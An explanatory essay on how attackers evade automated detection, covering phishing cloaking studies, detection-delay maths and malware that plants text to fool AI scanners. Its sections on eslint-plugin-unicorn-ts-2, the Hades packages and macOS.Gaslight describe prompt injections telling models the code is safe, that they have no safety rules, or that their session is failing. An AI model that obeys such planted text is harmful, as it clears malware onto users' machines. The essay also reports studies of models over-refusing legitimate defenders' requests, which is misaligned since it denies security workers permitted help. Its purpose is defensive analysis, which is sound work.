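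A lightweight classifier that examines every email first can reduce the harm from a timeout. It calculates a score in a fairly predictable time and doesn't follow instructions in the text, so a request for ten viewpoints won't make it run longer. It could also have flagged the login notice, which failed DMARC, claimed to come from Gmail and linked to a marketing service. If the score is high or low enough, the filter doesn't need to call the language model.

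The filter can also use the first score when the language model returns no verdict. Suppose the filter normally quarantines emails that score 0.9 or higher and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to the model. If the model times out on an email, the filter could quarantine it only if it scored above 0.6, instead of releasing or holding every such email. This would quarantine some harmless emails, but only among those that timed out.

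This defence depends on the first classifier giving phishing emails a high enough score. An attacker who can pad an email until it scores below 0.5 doesn't need to slow the language model, because the filter never sends the email to the model.

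## Phishing sites that delay their own detection

Phishers can gain hours by hiding the linked page from the software that checks it. Slowing a language model, as the fake login notice may have been meant to do, might gain an attacker a minute per email.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured what phishers gain when detection is delayed by hours. The researchers worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many fake login pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, or send victims there afterwards, so the company's records show when people visited the fake page. Between October 2018 and September 2019, the researchers traced visits to 404,628 phishing addresses this way. To track how attacks progressed, they counted visitors whose accounts criminals later entered or used for fraud.

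The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it almost nine hours after the first visit, when about 62 percent of the victims had already visited the page. (The invented payroll email drew clicks faster, with 85 percent in nine hours.) The average attack therefore gained about 7 percent of its victims per hour before detection and 3 percent per hour afterwards. Some of that drop would have happened without detection, because phishers send their emails in bursts and interest fades.

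Detection didn't protect everyone at once because warnings take time to reach browsers. One hour after detection, the pages were still 72 percent as effective as before. This fell to 44 percent after two hours and below 10 percent after about seven. Late detection could still limit the damage, because fraudulent transactions followed the victim's visit by five days on average. That often left the company time to secure the account, although the fastest transactions took less than an hour.

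Individual attacks differed widely from the average. The largest tenth accounted for 89 percent of the visitors whom the company could identify as customers, and the largest campaign ran for 259 days on a single hacked website. When Oest and colleagues reported the addresses of such campaigns, the attackers had often moved to new addresses by the time the warnings appeared. This evidence comes from one company's customers, and the method covered only 39 percent of the known phishing sites that imitated the company. It would have missed a site that copied every image and never sent victims to the real website.

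### How a page gets onto a blocklist

A browser blocklist is a list of harmful web addresses. When a user tries to open one, the browser shows a warning instead. Google Safe Browsing supplies the list for Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and Microsoft SmartScreen supplies Edge's.

The operator first has to find the address, for example through a user's report, a spam filter or records of newly registered domains. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, then fetches the page. Software classifies what the crawler received, sometimes with a person's help. If the verdict is "phishing", the operator adds the address to the list, and browsers receive the update.

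Machine learning matters most in the classification step. A model can score the page's content, the wording of its address and details such as the age of its domain. The operator has to keep false positives very rare, because each one blocks a legitimate website for everyone who uses the list. Chrome also looks for phishing on the user's device, and according to *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, the results feed into Google's blocklist. The final lookup needs no model, since the browser only compares an address with the list.

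*Sunrise to Sunset* found that the first report from a recipient came on average 9.6 hours after the email campaign began. Phishers can do little to prevent reports once they have sent thousands of emails, so they concentrate on what happens when the crawler visits the site.

### What the crawler sees

Cloaking means showing a harmless page to scanners and the phishing page to intended victims. A scanner might receive a "page not found" error, which the classifier correctly judges harmless, so it wrongly labels the phishing site's address harmless too.

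Some cloaking happens on the phisher's server, which checks where a request comes from before responding. Crawlers often connect from data centres or security companies' networks, while victims use home connections and phones. A site that imitates a French bank could send its fake login page only to phones in France. Phishing kits, which are ready-made software for running a phishing site, often include these filters, so phishers don't need to write their own. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) describes evasion as one of the kits' selling points, because it delays discovery and lets more victims visit without a warning.

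Other cloaking uses a script in the visitor's browser. The script may show the password form only after the visitor moves the mouse, presses a button or passes a CAPTCHA, so a crawler that does none of these receives a page without the form. People are used to CAPTCHAs on legitimate websites, so one may even make the fake site look more trustworthy. *CrawlPhish*, a study of these scripts, found that the share of phishing websites using them rose from 23 percent in 2018 to 34 percent in 2019, according to *Wild Wild Phish*, a talk by Oest's co-author Doupé.

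Phishers can also change the page over time. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues describe how attackers might send an email in the middle of the night, when its link leads to something harmless. The mail filter checks the link and delivers the message. A few hours later, before the recipient reads it, the attackers switch on the fake login page.

### PhishFarm: one report for each site

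Researchers can't easily measure the effect of cloaking on real phishing sites, because they don't know when each site went online or what it hides. In *PhishFarm*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2019) solved this by building their own sites. With PayPal's permission, they made 2,380 copies of its login page and put each on a new domain. The copies couldn't transmit passwords, and the researchers gave the addresses only to anti-phishing organisations.

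After a trial with 400 sites in 2017, the researchers ran the main experiment with 1,980 sites in July 2018. They reported 396 sites to each of five organisations, divided equally between six kinds of access filter, and checked the main desktop browsers for warnings at least every ten minutes for three days. For the sites reported to Google, the results depended heavily on the choice of filter.

| Who could see the fake login page | Share of sites blocked |
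|---|---|
| Everyone | 97% |
| Desktop users outside the United States | 95% |
| Anyone whose browser ran the page's script | 71% |
| Everyone except known security companies and bots | 11% |
| Desktop users in the United States | 3% |
| Phone users | 0% |

Google's first visit almost always came from a predictable address outside the United States. If that visit failed, Google stopped trying, so a site that accepted only US visitors was nearly safe from detection.

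Across all five organisations, browsers blocked 23 percent of cloaked sites and 49 percent of uncloaked sites, counting only those that a crawler had tried to fetch. Counting every site, the shares were 19 and 41 percent. The average time to the first warning was 238 minutes with cloaking and 126 minutes without. These averages leave out sites that no browser blocked within three days, including four-fifths of the cloaked ones, so the 112-minute difference greatly understates what phishers gained from cloaking.

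The experiment also found that Chrome, Safari and Firefox on phones showed no phishing warnings for some or all of the period between mid-2017 and late 2018, whether or not a site used cloaking, although their settings implied that warnings were on. Google and Mozilla fixed this after Oest and colleagues reported it.

### PhishTime: many reports for each site

*PhishFarm* probably underestimated how fast blocklists were, because it reported each site to only one organisation. In *PhishTime*, Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) reported most of their sites to several organisations at once and chose their evasion techniques by watching real phishers. Of 4,393 live phishing addresses, 183 had escaped prompt blocking, and 96 of those went offline without any browser blocking them.

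Between May 2019 and January 2020, the researchers launched 2,862 harmless sites in six rounds and watched each for a week. The table shows the share that desktop browsers blocked and the typical time from report to warning, in hours and minutes.

| Evasion | Google: blocked | Google: time | Microsoft: blocked | Microsoft: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0:57 | 93% | 2:48 |
| Page visible only to phones | 100% | 0:55 | 100% | 2:39 |
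| Server filter against known crawlers | 100% | 1:37 | 100% | 10:47 |
| Shortened link leading to a cloaked page | 86% | 2:58 | 88% | 12:45 |
| CAPTCHA | 0% | – | 43% | 3:06 |
| Mouse movement or a click required | 0% | – | 0% | – |

Google blocked a smaller share of the sites without evasion than of some cloaked sites only because of one round. In September 2019, a fault, apparently in PayPal's own detection system, cut Google's coverage of the plain sites to 65 percent. In the other five rounds, Google blocked between 98 and 100 percent of them.

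Simple cloaking no longer worked well against desktop blocklists, but combining evasion techniques still delayed detection. Using a shortened link with a cloaked page delayed detection by Google by two hours. At 7 percent of victims an hour, that delay would account for about 14 percent of an average attack's victims. The same combination delayed detection by Microsoft by almost ten hours, nearly half the length of an average attack.

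The second row makes users look safer than they were, because only phones could open those pages, and Chrome, Safari and Opera on phones blocked none of them. Firefox was the exception because its phone version used the full desktop list.

Google blocked none of the sites behind gates that required human behaviour. Microsoft blocked some of the CAPTCHA sites, but only because its software mistook their scrambled code for malware, and a phisher could easily change that code. Doupé reports a similar result for 150 test sites that required some action from the visitor. Chrome and Opera blocked none of them, and Edge blocked 21.

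Better reports led Google to block far more sites. In a separate comparison, Oest and colleagues sent Google only the address of some sites that were visible just to American visitors. For others, they used a new tool that could add a screenshot, the page's code and further details. Google blocked 20 percent of the first group, typically within 38 minutes, and 91 percent of the second, typically after ten hours. By the fifth hour, Google had already blocked as many sites in the second group as it ever blocked in the first, despite the second group's longer typical delay. A blocklist that misses all the difficult cases can easily have a short average delay.

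Removing a phishing site took longer than blocking it. One large takedown company needed a median of 23.6 hours to get real phishing sites offline, by which time an average attack would have been over.

### Phishing emails since 2024

These measurements are at least six years old, and the blocklists have changed. In December 2019, for example, Google began offering Chrome users live lookups, which removed up to half an hour of delay. Phishers have changed too. In 2019, only five of the 96 real phishing sites that no browser blocked used a CAPTCHA.

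Boulila and colleagues studied emails that reached employees of five companies between January and October 2024. Every email had passed the companies' commercial filters before an employee reported it and an expert confirmed that it was malicious. Of these 5,181 emails, 1,551 led to a working phishing page. Among 1,267 emails that tried to steal login details, 74 percent led to a page behind Turnstile, a free Cloudflare service that tests whether a visitor is a bot. A quarter led to a page that used Google's reCAPTCHA, usually as a second check after Turnstile.

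A defender can't block every page with such a check, because legitimate websites use the same services. The scanner therefore has to pass as a human visitor. Boulila and colleagues built a crawler that passed all three bot detectors, but only two of the seven other open-source crawlers they tested did the same. Some phishing pages also looked up the victim's email address in the attackers' records before showing anything. A scanner that passes as human still fails on those pages unless it arrives through a valid victim's link.

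The attackers also registered their domains a median of 24 days before the email arrived. Filters often distrust new domains, so the wait may have helped. However, some security companies treat a domain as new for its first 90 days, and a 24-day-old domain would still count as new to them.

The study couldn't determine which technique got an email through, because the filters' inner workings were secret. It also has no data on how common these techniques are in phishing that filters catch. It didn't time the blocklists, so it doesn't show how much time Turnstile gains a phisher. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, studied how long phishing sites survive after detection and still called for faster countermeasures. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes that the group, an anti-phishing industry association, measure the blocklist delay continuously with a successor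 to *PhishFarm*.

Attackers can also evade blocklists by using each address only briefly. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports 2025 figures from the email security company Cofense, which found that 76 percent of the first links in its customers' malicious emails appeared only once. Adding such a link to a blocklist protects nobody else, however quickly it is done. But 94 percent of these links relied on infrastructure that Cofense had seen before, which gives defenders something more lasting to track.

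### How weak clues lengthen the delay

A monitor that can't access the fake login page may still detect small clues, such as how many visitors go straight from an unknown site to a bank's real website, as many phishing victims do. A series of such visits is suspicious even though no single one proves anything.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to decide when such clues justify an alert. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. The studies above don't say that any blocklist uses it, but it shows how much time an attacker can gain by making each clue weaker. The monitor keeps a running score and updates it after every observation:

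*S*<sub>n</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>n−1</sub> + ln [ *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>) ])

Here *x*<sub>n</sub> is the latest observation, *f*<sub>1</sub> is its probability during an attack, and *f*<sub>0</sub> is its probability in normal conditions. The score starts at 0, and the monitor raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold *h*.

If 10 percent of visits to an ordinary site and 50 percent of visits to a phishing site end at the bank, each visit that ends there adds ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, to the score, and any other visit subtracts 0.59. On average, the score gains 0.51 per visit on a phishing site and loses 0.37 on an ordinary one. The score can't fall below zero, so it stays near zero on an ordinary site, and weeks of harmless behaviour don't offset later suspicious visits.

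The average gain during an attack is the information in each observation, *D*. The score therefore needs about *h*/*D* observations to reach the threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer. To have at least *γ* observations between false alarms on average, the monitor can set *h* to ln(*γ*), which gives

mean delay ≈ ln(*γ*) / *D*

With one false alarm in 10,000 observations, ln(*γ*) is 9.21. The delay is about 18 observations if *D* is 0.5, and about 184 if an attacker cuts *D* to 0.05. With one observation every ten minutes, that cut would move the alert from 3 hours to 31 hours, long after the average attack in *Sunrise to Sunset* had ended. If the observations are visits by potential victims, the attacker gets about 184 visits before the alert instead of 18.

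The defender can't easily recover this time by accepting more false alarms. With one false alarm in every 100 observations, a hundred times as many as before, the delay at *D* = 0.05 would still be about 92 observations. A cleverer test wouldn't help much either, because Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no other test with the same false alarm rate can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay.

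That result holds only if the monitor knows both probabilities, the observations are independent, and the attack stays the same once it begins. An attacker who adapts can break all three conditions.

The phisher in the example could send fewer victims on to the bank, so that only 20 percent of visits end there. A monitor set to the new figure would need about 207 visits to detect the site. If the monitor were still set to 50 percent, its score would fall by an average of 0.15 per visit, even though the site was harmful. It would raise an alert only if a chance run of suspicious visits pushed the score over the threshold.

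In *PhishTime*, the phishing sites that waited for mouse movement received an average of 37 crawler requests each, but no browser blocked any of these sites. If every crawler differs from a human visitor in the same way, repeated visits add nothing to the first, and a screenshot from a victim is more useful than more crawling.

The monitor also needs the attack to last until it has collected enough evidence. If it keeps a separate score for each address and needs 18 visits to detect phishing, a phisher can switch to a new address after ten and start again from zero. Keeping one score for a whole domain or server would stop this, but Boulila and colleagues found phishing pages on small businesses' hacked websites and on ordinary cloud services, where blocking the whole domain would also shut out legitimate visitors.

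## Malware that makes an AI scanner refuse to answer

Some malware authors leave the evidence in the file and add text meant to stop a language model from reporting it. Phishers instead use cloaking to hide the evidence from the scanner.

Much of this malware hides in packages, bundles of code that programmers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package can run code as soon as somebody installs it, so many development teams scan packages first. Some now use a language model because it can often explain what deliberately scrambled code does.

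In late 2025 the security company Koi found a sentence addressed to AI scanners in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, an npm package that imitated a popular code-checking tool but didn't check any code. The sentence, stored in a variable that the program never used, instructed the model to forget what it knew and asserted that the code was legitimate. On installation, the package collected the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to the attacker.

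The attacker apparently wanted AI tools to wrongly label the package "safe". Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled one, and its own scanner flagged the package because of that sentence. A simpler explanation for the package's almost 17,000 downloads is that npm never removed it, even though an open-source security project had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024. The vulnerability databases listed only that version, so the attacker could avoid their warnings by publishing a new one.

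*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the technique to FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Its opening lines tell AI models that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Over the next 15 months, Cisco Talos found the same lines, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

Unlike scrambled code, a false claim like this leaves the evidence visible but changes how the model interprets it, according to *ALIBI* (2026), a September paper on language models that analyse malware. The model often receives only selected strings and details from a program, so a short claim can strongly affect its analysis. Repeating harmless legal text didn't work, because it looked like padding.

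### Weapons text in the Hades packages

In June 2026, attackers put a different kind of text at the top of the malware in their Hades packages. These packages belong to the Shai-Hulud family, which steals developers' access keys and can use them to publish more infected packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files in 19 PyPI packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* raised the count to 60 files in 37 packages.

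The malicious code in these packages starts with a long comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. Socket, a security company, says the comment contains fake system instructions and content that violates AI providers' policies. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* adds that it tells the model it has no safety rules, then asks for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The attackers presumably wanted the model to refuse and stop before it analysed the code below.

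The security company StepSecurity (2026) interprets the text differently, as an instruction to models to ignore the code, classify the package as clean and write a favourable report. Six of the seven packages on StepSecurity's list are also on Socket's, so the two companies were describing largely the same files. The attackers may well have intended both outcomes, a wrong label from models that obeyed the text and no label from models that refused to answer.

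The aim is clearer in an npm package from the same wave, which Cohen (2026) analysed for the software company JFrog in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*. The package opened with text that resembled classified documents about weapon systems and contained no request for a "safe" verdict.

UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used a simpler version against a target in Ukraine. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a script meant to download and install further malware, with a comment that asked for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET infers that the group expected to encounter an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group had checked whether the victim's computer was running common malware-analysis tools.

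### How a refusal replaces the verdict

The scanner's software first gives the model its instructions, for example to act as a malware analyst and decide whether a file is dangerous. It then adds the file's contents, including any comments, to the same text.

The weapons text can cause a refusal in two ways. The model may decline because its safety training makes it refuse requests about weapons. Or a separate filter, often called a guardrail, may check the model's input and output and block the answer if either looks forbidden.

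Cohen watched a filter do this. The model had detected the danger and begun to report the scrambled code and the planted text when the filter deleted its answer and substituted a refusal.

The text can appear anywhere in a file and still trigger a filter that examines the whole file. Putting it first also stops scanners that read the file in order from reaching any code.

The scanner's software then receives a sentence such as "I can't help with this" instead of a label. If the software only searches the answer for reported problems, it finds none and may record the package as clean.

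Suppose a company's scanner checks 1,000 new package versions a day and the model refuses to judge 12 of them. Two are malware that contains text about weapons. The other ten are harmless packages that mention weapons for ordinary reasons, such as a word list for a content filter. A person needs 15 minutes to review each of the 12.

| Rule for a refusal | Two malicious packages | Ten harmless packages | Review time |
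|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Developers can install them | Developers can install them | None |
| Fail closed | The company blocks them | The company blocks them | None |
| Escalate to a person | The reviewer blocks them, if the review is accurate | Developers wait for the review | 3 hours |

Holding a package usually disrupts work less than holding an email, because developers can often keep using the previous version for a while. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) recommends a waiting period for all new releases anyway. Letting a malicious package through can do serious damage. Socket warns that one stolen access key may be enough for attackers to publish more malware.

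But attackers can exploit strict rules too. Someone who sneaks weapons text into a legitimate package could get its next update blocked, even if that update fixes a security flaw. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated a related attack in the laboratory, triggering false positives in safety filters to block legitimate requests to a language model. Attackers can also flood an escalation queue, like any other queue of alerts. If an attacker published 200 harmless packages with weapons text, a security company that scans the whole registry would have 50 hours of extra reviews.

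### Which models refused

Cohen gave one malicious file to several models in the ways people normally use them. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in the chatbot, the API and a coding agent. Gemini's chatbot detected the malware, but Gemini's filter blocked the answer in the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen reported both the malware and the planted text.

This is direct evidence that such text can suppress a verdict, though it comes from a single file and Cohen doesn't say how often he repeated each test. With Gemini, a developer who tried the file in the chatbot would see a correct verdict and might not realise that a scanner using the programming interface would get none.

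Tom's Hardware reports that an X user asked Anthropic's Fable to scan a Hades file and got a "Chat paused" message. This was a single attempt, which the article calls unscientific. Socket gives no refusal rates. Its AI scanner analysed one package from the campaign, langchain-core-mcp, but that package didn't include the file with the weapons text, so the result doesn't show that the scanner could resist that text.

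An earlier case study, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), found the opposite of what Cohen saw. Between March and April 2026, Guzmán Lorenzo added weapons text to readable code, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the code anyway. He tried this only once, with wording different from the attackers'. Cohen may also have been dealing with a different model or filter.

Guzmán Lorenzo got refusals by adding functions that behaved like malware. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 each refused in all three runs. However, his software counted words such as "malware" and "compromised" as signs of refusal. He checked ten answers by hand and agreed with the software each time, but if a model declines to help because a file is malware, a scanner can still use that answer to flag the file.

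*Acoda* (2026) tested a similar idea as a way to protect legitimate code from AI analysis. The researchers planted an example of a dangerous command, labelled as dangerous, in a part of the program that never runs. Two small models then analysed ten samples three times each. Both models sometimes refused, but each did so in fewer than half of its 30 attempts. The planted text also included an instruction not to analyse the code, so the danger warning may not have caused all the refusals.

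Talos's research covers more malware, with 84 samples from four families collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of test runs. This figure isn't a refusal rate, since some of the samples contained false claims that they were harmless.

These tests show that planted text can affect a model's answer. The text in Hades and in the Ukrainian attack shows what the attackers intended. But none of these sources traces an infection to a deployed scanner that refused to judge a file and let it through.

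### Fake system errors in macOS.Gaslight

An attacker can also try to stop an analysis without mentioning anything forbidden. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, analyses a program that steals browser data and saved passwords from Macs and lets its operator run commands on them. SentinelOne has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea.

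The program contains 38 fake system messages that report an expired login, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security flaws in the analysis itself. The attackers wrapped the messages in markers like those analysis software uses to separate its instructions from the file. An AI agent that mistook the messages for real ones might respond as if its session were failing, and stop the analysis or return an incomplete report. This could work even on a model with no safety filter.

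SentinelOne examined the program without running it and doesn't report testing the messages on a model, so its analysis shows what the messages were meant to do but not whether they work. Someone uploaded the program on 22 May to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, and on 23 June none of the static engines there flagged it. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 security vendors flagged it. The early misses are little evidence that the fake messages work, because a conventional engine compares code with known patterns and wouldn't act on a message saying that its login had expired.

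SentinelOne credits Check Point with the first public description of this kind of attack, in 2025. The sample Check Point described used a single direct instruction, and its code was so unfinished that Check Point Research was tempted to call it a proof of concept. By 2026, attackers were trying several ways to prevent a verdict. ESET describes an npm package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once) so that it never reached the code.

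### Checks that can't refuse

Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes Socket's assessment that the Hades text is "not a magical bypass against static detection". Rules that search for known pieces of malicious code still work, because the weapons text doesn't change that code. Software that parses a program can separate the comments from the instructions that run. Other tools measure how random a passage looks to help find scrambled code, or run the package in isolation and record what it does.

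The package that Cohen analysed had several warning signs that could be detected without AI. It supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything, yet it ran a script before installation. That script unscrambled a huge block of text and executed it as code. The package also required Bun, a program for running JavaScript, for no obvious reason.

Conventional checks can also miss this malware. Some Hades packages started it from compiled code, which a review of the Python source would not catch. The langchain-core-mcp package contained only the part that starts the malware and searched the computer for the rest, so a rule that expected both parts in one package could miss it.

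In *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026), ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, argues for combining several kinds of detection and says some older methods may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such products, but Cohen's example supports Janosik's argument.

### Do strict refusals weaken defenders?

AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests so that criminals can't use them to write malware or build weapons. But defenders often need to ask about the same subjects. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on defenders in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defended computer networks against professional attackers.

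Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 percent of all requests and 34.3 percent of those about malware analysis. These figures include vague, unhelpful answers as well as outright refusals. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the others.

The models refused 21.8 percent of requests from students who said they were authorised defenders, compared with 11.6 percent from everyone else. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation from these requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. This could be a problem for scanners, because their instructions often describe the model as a malware analyst. The models refused half of the requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper's other percentages imply that there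 were only about ten such requests.

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals give attackers an advantage, because attackers can choose models without safeguards while defenders usually have to use the standard ones. A student can also rephrase a refused question, but an automated system may fail without anyone noticing. This is a good argument about skilled attackers, but the study didn't measure how many less skilled ones give up when a model refuses, so it can't show whether looser safeguards would do more good than harm. The study's three models are also old, and current ones may refuse more or less often.

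Cohen thinks a chatbot is usually right to refuse when a stranger asks about live malware. Refusal becomes a problem when a company connects the same model to a scanner that treats a missing answer as a clean result. He warns that making models more cautious gives attackers a more reliable "off switch".

AI developers could keep strict filters for the public and relax them for verified security companies. They would have to attach the permission to the customer's account, because anyone can claim to be a defender in a prompt. This would reduce unnecessary refusals, but the scanner would still need a rule for handling those that remain.

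### Separating the text from the task

Cohen and Zscaler recommend separating the suspicious file from the model's instructions, so that the model treats the file only as material to analyse. This should help against a sentence like the one in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, but it may do little against a filter that reacts to forbidden subjects anywhere in the input. Attackers can also imitate the markers that separate the file from the instructions, as they did in the Gaslight messages, so a scanner would do better to use unpredictable markers.

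Deleting comments before the model receives the file would have removed the Hades text, but not the sentence Koi found in a variable or the fake errors in Gaslight. A July paper, also called *ALIBI* (2026), studies models that look for accidental security flaws and rejects deleting all comments, because earlier research found that comments help with this task. Comments are probably less useful for detecting malware, because the people who write it have a reason to lie in them.

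The July paper describes four alternatives. One tells the model to base its verdict only on the code. Another makes it analyse the code first and revise that analysis only if it finds a real mistake. The third gets this first analysis from a separate request that leaves the comments out, and the fourth has another model remove comments that the code can't confirm. These defences target false claims of safety, but the third could also help with refusals, because the scanner still has a verdict on the code alone if the model refuses the full file. In the fourth, the model that checks the comments might itself refuse when it reads the weapons text.

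A refusal can also be evidence that a file is malicious. Zscaler advises companies to escalate any file that a scanner refuses to analyse, and never to clear it. Fetterman points out that text meant for a model has to be readable, so defenders can search for it. Searching only for English phrases wouldn't be enough, because the sellers of the fake military glasses had already translated their hidden requests into several languages. A refusal isn't conclusive evidence, though. In the example of the 12 refusals, ten packages were harmless, so a scanner that labelled every refused file as malware would be wrong five times out of six.

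## Two attempts at full evasion: the Cylance bypass and the invisible-character campaign

A conventional check may still catch malware that stops a language model from reporting it. In 2019 two researchers in Sydney found that malware could evade one antivirus product by fooling a single model, because nothing else in the product corrected the model's mistake.

The product was PROTECT, made by Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought that year. It relied mainly on machine learning, and Cylance promised it could recognise new malware without frequent updates. Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber wanted to test this "pure AI" approach. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that they chose Cylance because it was well known and easy to download. The project, including the write-up, took them about a week.

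### How a game outweighed the malware

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the product measured about 7,000 features of each program and combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Many features depended on strings, which are pieces of text inside a program, such as menu labels and error messages.

Cylance also kept a short list of trusted programs, including the online game Rocket League, apparently to prevent false positives. Ashkenazy and Zini suspected that the main model had also learned to associate the game's strings with safe files, so they added those strings to the end of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. This raised Mimikatz's score from −852 to 999 without changing how the tool worked.

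A much simplified model shows how this can happen:

score = 1,000 × tanh(*m* + *g*)

Here *m* is the evidence from the malicious code, *g* is the evidence from the game's strings, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If *m* is −1.26 and there are no game strings, the score is about −850. If the strings add 6.2, the score rises to almost 1,000, even though *m* hasn't changed. The real model had several steps and far more inputs, but there too, evidence that a file was harmless could offset evidence that it was malicious. The game's strings had presumably appeared almost only in harmless files in the training data, so the model never learned to discount them when they appeared next to malicious code. Padding an email with newsletter text exploits the same weakness in spam filters.

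The researchers then added the strings to the ten most common kinds of malware in May 2019, and all ten passed. They also tested the strings on 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the average score rose from −920 to 630 and that about 84 percent of the files passed. Adding the strings several times raised the share to 88.5 percent, or 340 files.

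To check whether another part of the product would stop the malware when it ran, the researchers ran altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the product also used fixed rules and signatures, which match known malicious code, but that the AI took precedence. These extra checks add little protection if the model can override them.

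The researchers completely evaded one product on their own test machines. A criminal would also have needed to get the file onto a victim's computer, possibly past a mail or web filter, and neither Skylight Cyber nor Vice reports that anyone did so with this method. CERT Coordination Center's public warning about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), recommended adding such filters.

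### Cylance's reply and the fix

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first, but kept the game's name secret until September. On 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) replied that the method was not a "universal bypass" because it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. According to the CERT Coordination Center, the method worked on 50 percent of files in Cylance's own tests.

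The difference between 50 and 88 percent matters less when an attacker can try several pieces of malware. If each of five pieces has an independent 50 percent chance of passing, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one passes. The attacker could also buy the product and test which ones pass before sending any.

BlackBerry's fix had three parts. It changed the software that extracts features from a file to look for signs of tampering and keep them from affecting the score. It made the model able to detect when some features had too much influence, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. In the simplified formula, the second change might work like a limit on *g*. If the game's strings could add no more than 1, Mimikatz would score about −250 and still count as malicious.

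Such a limit might bring back false positives for games by giving less weight to their strings. Ashkenazy told Vice that the model favoured games because Cylance had been getting those errors.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings and make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough to manipulate. In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that the testing company SE Labs had used Skylight Cyber's technique and others to alter common malware, and that the latest version of PROTECT had caught every sample. BlackBerry had requested this test and didn't publish the number of samples. The next day, Skylight Cyber wrote that its method still worked on Cylance's home edition. It hadn't been able to check the business edition, which SE Labs had tested.

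### An invisible character in "funding"

Microsoft's email filter has many more layers. In February 2026, it began to receive huge numbers of phishing emails offering business loans and lines of credit, a campaign that Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) describe for Microsoft in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. The attackers had inserted a character that mail programs don't display inside words such as "funding", so recipients saw an ordinary word.

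The character is one of the little-used "tag characters" in Unicode, the standard that gives every letter and symbol a number. The Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23* explains that these characters were meant to label text, for example with its language, a use the standard now discourages. In 2025 they became known among AI security researchers as a way to hide instructions to language models. Microsoft found the campaign while searching for such instructions, but the emails it examined contained none, and the attackers used the characters only to split words.

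A simple filter rule might search for the exact string "funding". In the altered email, an extra character separates "fun" from "ding", so the rule doesn't match.

A machine-learning model may miss the word for a different reason. Before the model analyses an email, software splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, a step called tokenisation. "Funding" may be a single token that the model has often seen in loan scams. With the extra character, the model may instead receive "fun", an unknown symbol and "ding", which have little to do with loans.

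Normalisation can prevent this by first converting the text to a standard form. If the filter deletes invisible characters before it searches or tokenises the text, the word "funding" is whole again.

| How the filter processes the altered word | What it analyses |
|---|---|
| Searches the raw text | "fun", an invisible character and "ding", with no match for "funding" |
| Tokenises the raw text | Possibly "fun", an unknown symbol and "ding" |
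| Normalises the text, then searches or tokenises it | "funding" |
| Takes a picture of the email and reads the visible text | "funding" |

Microsoft's filter can use the last method, which is harder to fool with invisible characters because it reads what the recipient would see.

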